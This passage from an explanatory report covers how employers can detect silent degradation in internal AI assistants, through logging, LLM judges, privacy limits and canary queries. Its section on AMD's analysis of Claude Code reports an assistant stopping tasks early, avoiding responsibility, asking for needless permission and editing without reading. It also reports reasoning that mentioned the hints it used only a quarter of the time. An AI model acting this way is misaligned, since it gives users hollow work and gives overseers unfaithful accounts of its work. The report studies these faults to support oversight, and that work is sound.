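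Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the testers already knew there was a bug, and the result doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes.

The third change resembles the "keep answers short" instruction imagined for Ask Calder. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when it launched on April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and deleted lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus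 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic does not name that evaluation or say whether 3% means percentage points. The result is reasonable evidence that the instruction hurt some coding work, but it is not an estimate of how much worse Claude Code became for a typical user. It also shows that the choice of tests mattered, since the original set had shown no decline.

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code heavily, but their use did not initially reproduce any of the reported problems. Some ran a version for testing new features. The company has since promised to have more staff use exactly what customers use, run broad evaluations for every system prompt change, and release risky changes gradually. It did not list privacy controls among the obstacles this time.

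| Change | Introduced | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 (fully rolled out September 18) | 30 (44) |
| Wrong TPU setting | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Faulty ranking of tokens | August 25, 2025 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3 | 10; 18 |
| Lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
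| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

(Anthropic's own records disagree by a day about some of these dates, including those of the ranking fault.)

The length limit lasted only four days. Anthropic had already been investigating complaints since early March. The three changes affected different groups of users on different schedules, so from outside they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, noting that the postmortem appeared roughly seven weeks after the first change.

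### What the cases imply for a tool with 300 users

Both cases became public because Claude has very many outside users. These users complained, compared examples and, in 2026, canceled subscriptions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the 2026 repairs possible.

If an internal tool has 300 users who each send five requests a working day, and 0.8% of those 1,500 requests go wrong, the tool gives 12 bad answers a day. If one bad answer in 200 leads to a complaint, IT will receive a complaint roughly once every 17 working days. A public product with a million users and the same usage and rates would receive 200 complaints a day. The complaint rate is invented, but the ratio of complaints between the two products would be the same at any other rate.

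A small tool's exposure to misrouting in 2025 depended heavily on where its owner bought the model. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, which would be about three of the 1,500 daily requests. On Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%, or less than one request in 166 working days. The 2026 changes would not have affected an assistant like Ask Calder if it called Anthropic's API through its own harness, but they did affect employers whose programmers used Claude Code.

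Judging by these cases, routine maintenance can make an assistant worse without breaking it, and good engineering does not reliably prevent this. Most of the six changes were meant to make something faster, cheaper or more correct. Vendors and IT departments make similar changes to internal assistants when they trim a prompt, lower a setting to save money or alter how much of a conversation the model can see. An employer with one engineer on the tool is unlikely to catch a subtle fault with the methods that failed at Anthropic, but it changes fewer things at once, so each complaint has fewer possible causes.

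Quality drops are a particular concern in automated uses, such as an internal tool that summarizes invoices overnight, because nobody is watching the model work. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) observed that the drops are obvious when a person works with Claude Code interactively and can steer it back.

These two cases don't establish how often assistants degrade, though, because both happened at one company and are known because people noticed them. Anthropic changes its software far more often than most IT departments do, so it has more chances to break something, but it also tests far more. Two postmortems aren't enough to tell which difference matters more, and therefore whether a 300-user tool degrades more or less often than Claude did.

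### The claim that 91% of language models drift within 90 days

Articles about monitoring often give a rate for behavioral drift. TianPan.co's *The Six-Month Cliff* (2026) cites "industry data" that 91% of language models in production show measurable behavioral drift within 90 days of deployment. It links to *Your LLM Is Lying to You Silently*, a post by the engineer Mohit Verma, which gives the same figure and credits InsightFinder, a company that sells drift monitoring. Neither article names a study, a sample of companies or a definition of drift, so they provide no way to trace the figure beyond InsightFinder.

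Verma warns that the figure is vendor-reported and that nobody has independently verified the method, but TianPan.co omits the warning. Verma also reports, based on internal tests of 12 deployments, that in about 87% of cases a certain shift in answer length matched a drop in quality that users noticed. TianPan.co repeats the 87% as a general fact about language models without mentioning the 12 deployments.

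*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2022) reports a 91% figure, but for conventional predictive models rather than AI assistants. The researchers tested whether these models lose accuracy as they age, using 32 datasets: next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports and the closing prices of 11 stocks. They trained four standard types of model on each dataset (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network), for a total of 128 pairings.

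For each pairing they ran thousands of simulated deployments. They picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the preceding year of data, left it unchanged and tested it on data from dT days later. The measure was the relative error,

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) ÷ MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a value of 2 means its squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairings, or about 116 of them.

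None of the models was a language model, and the paper came out four months before ChatGPT. The 91% figure is not limited to the first 90 days. The models' simulated ages could reach half the span of a dataset, or about five years for the Basel weather records. One neural network predicted accurately for a year before it began to fail. The datasets were chosen for the experiment, partly for their long and complete records, and are not a sample of what companies have deployed.

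Monitoring vendors have generalized this result to all machine-learning models. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) describes the experiment fairly in its first sentence, but its headline covers every model. Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* presents the headline claim as the study's finding. It also lists "Cambridge" among the institutions behind the research, apparently because MIT's address is in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

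Later articles about language models repeat the 91% figure. CoreProse opens an article about companies' language models and agents with the claim that 91% of models degraded "across 32 datasets", which matches the 2022 experiment. Delos Intelligence's *AI Model Drift* (2026) applies the figure to enterprise AI models over 12 months and cites a different source, the monitoring firm Evidently AI.

| Source | 91% of what | Period |
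|---|---|---|
| Vela and colleagues | 128 pairings of a predictive model with a dataset | No fixed period; up to years |
| NannyML | Machine-learning models | "In time" |
| CoreProse | Models, in an article about enterprise language models | "Over time" |
| Verma, crediting InsightFinder | Language models in production | 90 days |
| Delos Intelligence | Enterprise AI models | 12 months |

The 90-day claim probably began as a garbled version of the 2022 result, since a second independent study would be unlikely to find exactly 91% too. This is a guess, because neither Verma nor TianPan.co links the claim to that paper.

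Even when reported accurately, the paper's findings have little bearing on internal assistants. Vela and colleagues kept each model fixed while the world changed, which is one way an assistant can go wrong, but their experiment did not include moved aliases, edited prompts or broken indexes. A model that predicts tomorrow's share price from last year's patterns also degrades for different reasons than one that looks up the leave allowance in a document. Another finding may carry over better. Some models stayed accurate on average while their errors became much more variable, so a steady average did not prove that users could still rely on them.

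### The 67% attributed to Gartner

The other common figure is lower and is attributed to a more reputable source, the research firm Gartner. Latitude, which sells a monitoring tool, writes that by March 2026 Gartner had reported measurable drift within 90 days in 67% of enterprise language-model deployments. Latitude gives no title, date or link for the Gartner report.

Gartner has published on behavioral drift, but its public material does not estimate how common it is. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026), a July 21 article on this kind of drift, gives no figure, and neither does the public summary of Capellari and Zimmerhansl's research note, *AI Model Updates Are Now a Board Level Revenue Risk* (2026). The summary calls behavioral drift "largely invisible" until it disrupts important decisions. In a March 30 press release, Gartner (2026) predicts that companies will invest in observability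 (tools for seeing what a language model is doing) for half of their generative AI deployments by 2028, up from 15% at the time of the release.

The claim that 67% of deployments had drifted could still be in a report that only Gartner's clients can read, but it would be surprising if anyone knew this. If 15% of deployments had observability tools in early 2026, a researcher would have had to test a large sample of companies' assistants independently or ask managers, most of whom had no tool for detecting drift.

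Other statements in these articles are easy to check, and some are wrong. Latitude says GPT-4's score on prime numbers fell "without a version change", but Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions. TianPan.co says Anthropic no longer lets customers pin a version, but Anthropic promises in its documentation that the weights behind each model ID are fixed. Most of the companies that repeat the drift figures also sell a remedy for drift. The figures could still be correct, but without a traceable method, neither the 91% nor the 67% is evidence about internal assistants.

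The phrase "measurable drift" would be too vague even if a proper survey supported it, because with enough test questions an organization can measure a very small change in almost any assistant, and some changes are improvements. A useful estimate would state how large a decline counted as drift, over what period, and how the researchers chose the assistants they examined. Outside tracking of 189 endpoints comes closer to a known denominator, but it covers providers' services, not the tools employers build on them.

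### Why incident databases cannot fill the gap

Several organizations keep databases of harmful events involving AI. A participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that these databases depend on news coverage. That dependence makes them a poor guide to how common cases are among internal tools.

A database of public incidents also leaves out silent degradation by definition. Claude's two episodes became candidates for such a database only after enough users had complained. Better reporting by journalists would not fix this, because the people who could supply the missing cases work at the companies where the degradation occurs and often don't notice it.

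Incident counts also lack a denominator, such as the number of assistants in use. If a database recorded 10 failures of internal assistants one year and 20 the next, the count alone wouldn't show whether the assistants had become less reliable, twice as many companies were using them, or reporters had become more interested.

### Employers' own accounts

The best substitute for a survey would be first-hand accounts from employers that found degradation in their own tools. The closest example is a public analysis of Claude Code in 2026, based on logs from a team at the chipmaker AMD. LeadDev attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI there. It reported a decline in a tool the company's staff depended on, and Anthropic later confirmed faults from the same period. Claude Code's lead disputed part of the analysis, and Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all of it.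 Many other companies also used Claude Code and could report problems with it, whereas the HR department at Calder would not have outside users reporting problems with its assistant.

Other accounts are weaker evidence. Latitude says the company CallSphere added the word "concise" to a prompt in April 2026, after which its system skipped booking confirmations and booking revenue fell 11% in a week. This fits what Anthropic found about its length limit, but Latitude gives no source, and the system presumably served customers rather than employees. Verma describes a programming pipeline that handled 50,000 requests a day, where a decline went unnoticed for 19 days and affected 340 users. Verma doesn't name the company, and the post recommends the method that supposedly cut the detection delay to 3.2 days.

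Employers have little reason to publish cases of their internal assistants degrading. A company that finds its assistant quoting last year's handbook can simply replace the file, and writing about the episode would only embarrass the company or its vendor. Companies that don't check for degradation have no cases to report. The public record would therefore look much as it does now whether degradation was rare or common.

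## Logs and the measures drawn from them

When the planner complains that Ask Calder gave the wrong leave allowance, an IT engineer will probably ask it the same question. If HR has deleted the old handbook in the meantime, it will answer 18 weeks and the engineer will close the complaint. To find out what went wrong the first time, the engineer needs a record of the original request and everything that went into the answer. Over months, the same records can reveal a change that no single employee would notice.

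### What a log entry must hold

A log entry for the planner's question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and request number | June 9, 2026, 10:42; request 58113 |
| User | Code 7F2, warehouse staff |
| Question | "How many weeks of paid parental leave do I get, and how many have I left?" |
| Earlier messages | None |
| Model requested | `large-latest` |
| Model that answered | `large-2026-05-20` |
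| Harness | System prompt version 31; vendor release 4.8; document index built June 2 |
| Settings | Reasoning effort: medium (provider's default); answer limit: 800 tokens |
| Documents retrieved | Handbook 2025, p. 41 (relevance 0.88, fingerprint a91c); Handbook 2026, p. 43 (relevance 0.86, fingerprint e07d) |
| Tool call | Leave lookup; result: 6 weeks taken |
| Answer | "You get 16 weeks of paid leave and have 10 left." Source: Handbook 2025, p. 41 |
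| What the user did next | Opened the source link; sent no further message that day |

This entry shows the cause of most of the error. The lookup returned the right number of weeks taken and the model subtracted correctly, but the allowance came from the 2025 handbook, which the search had ranked just above the 2026 one. An engineer who had only the model names might have blamed the provider, because the alias had been switched to a new model in May.

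The new model may still be part of the cause. It received both passages, and the old model might have based its answer on the newer one. If the provider still offers the old model, the engineer can check by sending the logged request to each model several times, since answers vary.

Some of these fields are easy to leave out. If Calder never sets the reasoning effort, a simple log will leave that field blank and won't show a change in the provider's default. The log should therefore record the value in use, where the provider reports it. It should also record the result of each tool call, because the balance in the HR system will be different by August. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a passage's text, and it changes if anyone edits the passage.

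The name of the model that answered may stay the same even when the assistant's behavior changes. The faults at Anthropic in 2025 were in the software around the models, so a customer's log would probably have shown the usual model name throughout. The last field is ambiguous, because a planner who sends no further message may be satisfied or may have gone to ask HR.

A company should keep these records where the assistant itself cannot alter or delete them.

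### OpenTelemetry's unfinished standard

Calder's vendor, its model provider and its own IT team may each record the same event under a different name. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is trying to fix this by defining common formats for the records software produces as it runs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation, and a trace links all the spans that belong to one request. The planner's question could produce one span for the document search, one for the leave lookup and one for each call to the model.

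OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines standard field names. `gen_ai.request.model` records the requested model and `gen_ai.response.model` records the model that responded, so a company that logs both can see when an alias starts pointing to a different model. Other fields cover temperature, token counts, tool calls and why the model stopped generating. In the version current in April 2026, the fields for a model call did not include the harness version, the reasoning effort or what the user did next, so a company would have to add those itself. The entry for a retrieved document requires only an identifier and a relevance score. If HR overwrites the old handbook with a new one under the same identifier, those two fields won't show that the text has changed.

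By default, tools that follow the conventions leave out the most useful part of the record, the instructions, questions and answers, unless the customer opts in. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives three reasons: prompts contain personal data, they can exceed the size limits of monitoring tools, and a monitoring vendor's access controls are probably looser than those on the company's own database. These are good reasons, but a company that only switches on standard tracing will get model names, token counts and timings without the answers. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. As of April, it had not documented a common way to write that reference.

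OpenTelemetry is still revising the conventions. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 renamed the provider field, 1.38 added a record for evaluation results, 1.40 added document retrieval, and 1.41 added reasoning tokens. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June and had made no official release from it by August 21. On December 4, Holloran wrote that everything there still had the status "Development" and advised readers not to build a dashboard they couldn't rename.

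Instrument change is a change in how behavior is recorded or graded that looks like a change in the behavior itself. A renamed log field can have this effect. *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* (Anhaia) describes a dashboard that filters on the standard name for the requested model and misses 40% of the records, because one toolkit writes `llm.model_name` instead. If those records came mostly from one department, the dashboard's averages would shift when the department adopted the toolkit, even if the assistant behaved the same.

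Token counts can mislead in the same way. Providers cache recently used text to save work, and Holloran found that they count it differently. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, while Anthropic reports them separately. Suppose each of Ask Calder's requests contains 6,000 tokens, 5,000 of them cached. If Calder moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and plotted each provider's main input figure on the same chart, the prompts would appear to shrink from 6,000 tokens to 1,000. An engineer might then look for missing handbook passages. OpenTelemetry's convention is to record total input tokens, so the logging code has to add Anthropic's separate input counts together first.

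Recording all this takes work, and the employer may not be able to do it alone. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), connecting each new software framework takes substantial engineering time, and the project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of that work. Some companies route all model traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between their applications and the model providers, and log it there. Wang, whose company sells a gateway, acknowledges that the gateway can't record searches and tool calls that bypass it. At Calder, the document search runs in the vendor's software, so IT would need the vendor to supply that part of the log.

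### What the common measures can miss

Many companies start with measures of usage. TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics firm, built an internal assistant that answers staff questions from company documents and code. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant's monitoring system, which tracks the number of messages and users, the average response time and the average number of messages per session. These figures could all stay steady while the answers got worse. A rise in messages per session could mean that staff like the tool or that they need several attempts to get an answer. Reyero Lobo and colleagues present these figures as a starting point and mention feedback channels, interviews and automatic evaluation as further steps.

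**Answer length** is easy to compute and needs no human judgment. Tracking it would have revealed that GPT-4's replies to the prime-number questions got shorter, but would not reveal a change from "18 weeks" to "16 weeks". Answer length also depends on the questions. Suppose Ask Calder's replies average 120 words for full-sentence questions and 60 words for four-word messages. If the share of full sentences falls from 70% to 30%, the average answer shrinks from 102 words to 78, even though the assistant treats each kind of message as before. Comparing answers to similar questions removes most of this effect.

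**The refusal rate** is the share of requests that the assistant declines or says it can't answer. Software often counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that", so a new model that words its refusals differently will seem to refuse less. A real fall is also hard to interpret. If Ask Calder stops telling employees that it found no relevant policy, the search may have improved, or the model may have started inventing policies. Someone has to read a sample of the answers to find out which.

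**Citation checks** come closer to measuring whether an answer is right. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot at Bloomberg in which 55 users in roles such as operations, legal and support sent an internal assistant about 4,000 questions. Some answers linked to pages that the search had not retrieved. Others cited a real document that didn't contain the supporting text, which the paper calls "citation drift" (the term doesn't refer to change over time). In other cases the document was right but too long or disorganized for users to find the relevant passage.

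They then tested several methods on about 500 questions from the pilot, using two open models. When a prompt only told the model to cite its sources, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger model's contained at least one link that the search had not returned. An employer can run this check on every answer using only the logs, by comparing the answer's links with the list of retrieved documents. They also measured how often an answer cited at least one document that an expert had marked as sufficient. The smaller model did so in 52% of its answers and the larger model in 73%, but this measure requires an expert to go through the questions first.

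Kabra and colleagues also built a pipeline that compares the wording of each passage the model extracts with the document it cites. If p is the passage and d the document, the overlap is

|Gₙ(p) ∩ Gₙ(d)| ÷ |Gₙ(p)|,

where Gₙ is the collection of all runs of n consecutive words, typically five. A passage passes if the overlap exceeds 0.7. With this filter, no answer in the test cited a document that the search had not returned, and the share citing an approved document rose to 77% and 93%.

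The overlap measure can miss errors in answers to policy questions. A 30-word passage contains 26 runs of five words. If the model changes one word in the middle, such as "eighteen" to "sixteen", five runs no longer match, but the other 21 do, so the overlap is 0.81 and the passage passes. An exact copy from last year's handbook would score 1. Citation checks test only whether an answer matches its source, so somebody still has to check whether the source is current.

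**Retries** include both requests the harness automatically resends after an error and questions an employee asks again. Automatic retries point to trouble with the provider, but they may be missing from the logs. Holloran warns that misplaced logging code makes a rejected request followed by a successful one look like a single fast call. Repeated questions, like rephrasing and other implicit feedback, are more useful for judging quality, but they miss employees who give up on the assistant.

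**Files read before an edit** is a measure for coding assistants. Before changing a function, a programmer usually looks at the code that calls it, and an assistant that edits without reading is more likely to break something. The measure can mislead if the assistant reads fewer but longer files, or if the programmer pastes the relevant code into the request. It nevertheless became the best-known number in an employer's complaint about Claude Code.

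### AMD's analysis of Claude Code

AMD's Stella Laurenzo posted her team's analysis of Claude Code to GitHub in early April 2026. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), the analysis covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. Laurenzo argued that Claude Code had shifted from a "research-first" style, in which it read files and gathered context before acting, to an "edit-first" style.

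| Measure | Earlier | Later | Does Anthropic's reply undercut it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reads before an edit | 6.6 | 2 | No |
| Rewriting a whole file instead of part of it | Not stated | Twice as often | No |
| Stop-hook violations | None before March 8 | About 10 a day through the end of March | No |
| Median length of recorded reasoning | 2,200 characters in January | 600 characters in March | Largely |

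The first and third rows come from Claw Times, which cites The Register. The figure for rewrites comes from AI Productivity's *AMD Director Documents Claude Code's Decline*, and the reasoning lengths come from Rentier Digital. These outlets all summarized the same GitHub post, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the numbers.

A stop hook is a script that runs when the assistant tries to finish. AMD's script checked for signs that Claude was avoiding responsibility for a problem, stopping too early or asking for unnecessary permission. The count of zero before March 8 is informative only if the team was already running the script by then, or later ran it over the older transcripts. If the script was first installed on March 8 and never run on older transcripts, the jump would reflect the start of measurement rather than a change in Claude's behavior.

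Claude Code's lead, bcherny, replied on Hacker News that a display setting had probably influenced the analysis. The setting hides the model's reasoning from the screen and keeps the raw reasoning out of the transcripts stored on the user's computer. According to the reply, it doesn't change how much the model reasons. Anyone who measured reasoning from those transcripts could therefore underestimate how much the model had reasoned.

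The reply from bcherny is a strong objection to the fall in reasoning length by March, but a weaker one to any fall before the setting took effect. In the same Hacker News thread, noxa, who wrote the analysis, described a drop in reasoning length before the redaction and a correlation used to study the period after it. The GitHub post put the decline at about 67% by late February. It is unclear whether all of that decline came before the setting took effect, because the setting's internal name includes the date February 12, and some transcripts from late February may already have lacked reasoning.

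bcherny also named two deliberate changes that could have reduced reasoning. From February 9, when Opus 4.6 launched, the model decided for itself how long to reason, and from March 3 the default effort was medium. Only the first was early enough to explain a decline by late February. So the reply disputes the size of the decline and offers an intended cause for some of it, but it doesn't show that reasoning stayed the same.

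Even complete reasoning text would not reliably show how a model reached its answer. Another commenter in the same thread quoted Anthropic's research, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used to answer questions only 25% of the time. A shorter version of the reasoning might leave out part of the work that led to an answer.

The other three measures don't depend on stored reasoning, because reading a file, rewriting it or trying to stop leaves its own record. They are good evidence that Claude Code's behavior changed for this team, but weaker evidence of why. Smaller tasks or a better search tool could also reduce the number of reads. Laurenzo described the team's work as "very consistent", according to Claw Times, which makes a change in tasks less likely. Comparing similar tasks before and after the change, and counting the edits the programmers had to undo,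 would have been more convincing than averaging over all sessions.

The cause is still disputed. noxa attributed the problem to Anthropic reducing reasoning when its servers were busy, and wrote that it persisted at maximum effort and with the model's control over its own reasoning switched off. If so, neither of the two changes in the reply explains it. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning, which Anthropic later confirmed, began only on March 26. But a customer's transcripts don't show how busy Anthropic's servers were, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that the company denied that its changes were linked to a shortage of computing power.

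The analysis was possible only because AMD's team had kept its logs. noxa wrote in the thread that Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 20 days by default, and that anyone who hadn't changed the setting or made a backup had "only memories to go off of". Another commenter said the default was 30 days. noxa recommended keeping transcripts for a year.

### Human review and LLM judges

Most of the measures above still require someone to read answers. Calder can't read them all, so it has to take a sample, and the choice of sample determines which errors reviewers can find. If they read only the answers that employees marked as bad, they'll find the failures that annoyed people and miss the errors that seemed plausible. A random sample avoids that problem but may contain very few examples of any one subject. Suppose Ask Calder answers 6,000 questions a month, 80 of them about parental leave.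 A random sample of 200 would include about three leave questions. A better method is to draw, say, 30 answers from each important subject, and then weight each subject by its share of all questions when estimating the overall error rate.

Many companies keep only a fraction of traces to save money, which can bias the sample that reviewers see. Tracing software that keeps only failed and slow requests will discard the fast, fluent, wrong answers that reviewers most need. Software that selects traces at the start of a request can use the model's name but not the answer, which doesn't exist yet. OpenTelemetry recommends that any separate process for storing text run whether or not the tracing software keeps the span, so a company can sample answers independently.

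Reviewers also need the policy that applied on the day of each question, because an answer of 16 weeks was correct in December and wrong in January. Their standards can shift too, since they may become stricter or more tired after reading a thousand answers. Calder can test for this by hiding the dates and mixing in some answers that the same people graded months earlier. If they now grade those answers differently, part of any trend comes from the reviewers.

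An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, can read far more than people can. It typically receives the question, the answer, some reference material and grading instructions, and returns a score with an explanation. If its only reference material is the passages Ask Calder retrieved, and those came from the old handbook, the judge will approve an answer of 16 weeks. Many judges also favor longer answers, so a judge might mark a model down for being concise. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as one of the field's open questions.

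The judge usually runs on a rented model too, and its endpoint can change for the same reasons as the assistant's. If p is the share of answers that are really good, g the share of good answers that the judge passes, and b the share of bad answers that it passes, then the pass rate it reports is

p · g + (1 − p) · b.

A change in g or b moves the reported rate even if p stays the same. Suppose Calder's judge runs on an alias, and the provider moves the alias at the end of March. The table compares March with two possible Aprils:

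| Month | Good answers (p) | Good answers passed (g) | Bad answers passed (b) | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90% | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| April, stricter judge | 90% | 88% | 10% | 80.2% |
| April, more lenient judge | 80% | 97% | 55% | 88.6% |

With the stricter judge, the dashboard shows a drop of more than eight points, although Ask Calder is as good as before. The lenient judge is more dangerous because the reported rate hardly moves even though twice as many answers are bad as in March. This could easily happen if the assistant and the judge use the same alias, because one switch would change both.

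Pinning the judge to a fixed model helps until the provider retires it. Calder should therefore keep a set of old answers that people have graded, and have the judge grade them again at regular intervals and whenever anyone changes its model or instructions. If its verdicts on the same answers shift, the judge has changed. The graded set also provides estimates of g and b, from which Calder can correct the reported rate r:

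p = (r − b) ÷ (g − b).

For the stricter judge, this gives (0.802 − 0.10) ÷ (0.88 − 0.10), or 90%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of g and b. Estimates from 50 answers will be rough, and estimates from graded answers that are all about expenses may not apply to questions about leave. When g and b are close, the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad, and small errors in the estimates will make the corrected figure useless.

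The log should include the judge's model and the version of its instructions with each score. OpenTelemetry's record for evaluation results has fields for a score, a label, an explanation and a link to the answer. Wang stresses that the record only stores a verdict reached by another program or person, so using the standard format doesn't make the verdict more reliable.

### What privacy law allows an employer to log

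Anyone who can reconstruct the planner's answer from the log can also learn that the planner may be about to have a child. Other employees will use Ask Calder for questions about sick pay, grievance procedures or notice periods. Under data protection law in the EU and the UK, these questions are personal data if the employer can link them to an individual. Replacing the name with a code such as 7F2 doesn't change their status as long as somebody at the company can match the code to the person. Health information gets additional protection.

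The law allows such logs but restricts them. Calder needs a legal basis for keeping them and has to tell staff what it collects and why. Consent is usually a poor basis, because an employee can't easily refuse an employer. Calder may keep only the data its stated purpose requires, and only for as long as that purpose requires. Employees can ask for copies of their data. If the stated purpose is to check the assistant's quality, a manager shouldn't use the log to find out who has been asking about notice periods. The breakdown by individual user at TVS would need a particularly good reason, since a breakdown by department is usually enough to find a failing assistant. Some companies also have separate duties to keep logs, which can conflict with these limits.

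In some countries, employee representatives also have a say. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor behavior or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In January 2024, the Hamburg labor court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own browser accounts, partly because the employer had no access to what they typed. An employer that logs every question to its own assistant couldn't use that argument. If Calder had a depot in Hamburg with a works council, it would normally need the council's agreement before switching on the logs. The agreement could specify who may read them and rule out their use in appraisals.

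Restricting access is the most practical safeguard. Engineers can do much of their work with model names, document identifiers and tool errors. Only a few named reviewers, preferably outside the employee's chain of command, need to see the text of conversations. This restriction slows investigations, as it did at Anthropic in 2025. Calder could reduce the delay by letting employees release a single conversation to IT when they report a problem.

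Retention is harder, because a baseline needs old data. If Calder deletes everything after 30 days, it can't compare June's answers with March's, or have a new judge grade the old ones. One compromise is to delete the text after a month or two but keep the computed measures, the versions of each component and a small set of graded answers from which a person has removed identifying details. Calder could still see from the stored measures that answers got shorter, but it couldn't compute a new measure on the deleted text. AMD's team could count stop-hook violations and file reads over several months because it had kept whole sessions, but most of what an assistant writes about code is less sensitive than a question about parental leave.

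Employees may ask different questions if they know that somebody may read them. In an invented example, 20% of the questions Ask Calder receives concern sensitive matters. It answers 80% of these well and 92% of the others, so its overall success rate is 89.6%. Calder then announces that reviewers will read a sample of conversations, and employees take most of their sensitive questions elsewhere, so that these fall to 5% of the total. The success rate rises to 91.4% even though the assistant hasn't improved, and it has become less useful to employees who no longer feel able to ask it about sick pay. If the mix of subjects changes soon after a privacy notice, the company should be suspicious of any trend that begins at the same time. It generally can't avoid this problem by keeping the monitoring secret, since the law generally requires employers to tell staff about it.

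### Clio and other aggregate analysis

Aggregate analysis lets a company learn from conversations without having people read them. Anthropic built one such system, Clio, to study how people use Claude, and described it in 2024. A language model writes a short description of chosen features of each conversation, such as the user's task, and is told to omit personal details. Clio then uses an embedding model to group similar descriptions. A language model gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups into broader categories. Before analysts see the groups, Clio drops those with too few users or conversations and checks the summaries for private information.

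For Calder, such a system could show that drivers had started asking about tachograph rules or that questions about parental leave had doubled. That would help distinguish a change in the questions from a change in the assistant. It could also estimate how often employees in each group seemed dissatisfied, though those estimates would depend on another model's judgment.

The summaries leave out details that quality checks often need. In a month, 12 of 80 conversations about parental leave may contain the wrong allowance, but the summary would probably be "employees ask how much parental leave they can take" whether the answers gave 16 weeks or 18. A rare failure may not form a group. The minimum group size is a bigger problem for a firm of 1,400 people than for a provider with millions of users. If the minimum were 100 users, Calder's analysts would not see the leave questions. If it were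 five, a group of conversations about night shifts at a small depot might identify the people in it even without their names.

Comparisons over time can also mislead if Calder changes the model that writes the descriptions. The same conversations may fall into different groups, and a subject can seem to grow because another has split up. Running the old and new models on the same month of conversations would show how much of the difference came from the switch, but only if Calder still had that month's text.

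## Canary queries

Calder can avoid much of the privacy and retention problem by asking some of the questions itself. A canary query is a fixed test request that a company sends repeatedly to its live assistant to compare the answers over time. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground, whose collapse warned them of carbon monoxide. Canary queries contain no private employee information, so Calder can keep the answers for years and let any engineer read them. Because the questions stay the same, a falling score can't be due to a change in what employees ask.

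Canary queries are different from canary releases, in which a company gives a new version to a few users first, and to everyone else if nothing goes wrong. GitHub does something similar when it switches some of its own staff to a new model in Copilot, its coding assistant. A canary release helps only when the company knows it has a new version, while canary queries can also catch unannounced changes. Canary queries are also useful during a canary release, because the usual checks cover errors and speed, and a prompt change that makes an assistant more sycophantic produces no errors (TianPan.co, 2026).

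A canary string is a distinctive marker planted in data to find out where the data ends up. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes planting such markers among the private examples in a model's prompt, then asking questions that reveal whether the model has seen them. Calder could add a fictitious employee's name to a confidential salary file and check whether it ever appears in the assistant's answers.

### Choosing the questions

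A set for Ask Calder might include these:

| Canary query | What a correct answer contains | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| "How many weeks of paid parental leave do I get, and how many have I left?" | 18 weeks; 12 left; the year-of-service condition; a link to the 2026 handbook | Common, and needs both the document search and the HR system |
| "hotel limit per night" | £95 | Short, like the messages drivers send |
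| "I hurt my back unloading yesterday. Do I have to report it?" | Yes; the right form; the deadline | Rare, but a wrong answer is costly |
| "How much sick leave has my supervisor taken?" | A refusal, with no details | Tests privacy |
| "How much sick leave have I taken?" | The correct number of days | Similar to the previous question, but legitimate |
| "Does Calder pay for gym membership?" | A statement that the documents don't cover this | Tests whether the assistant invents a policy |

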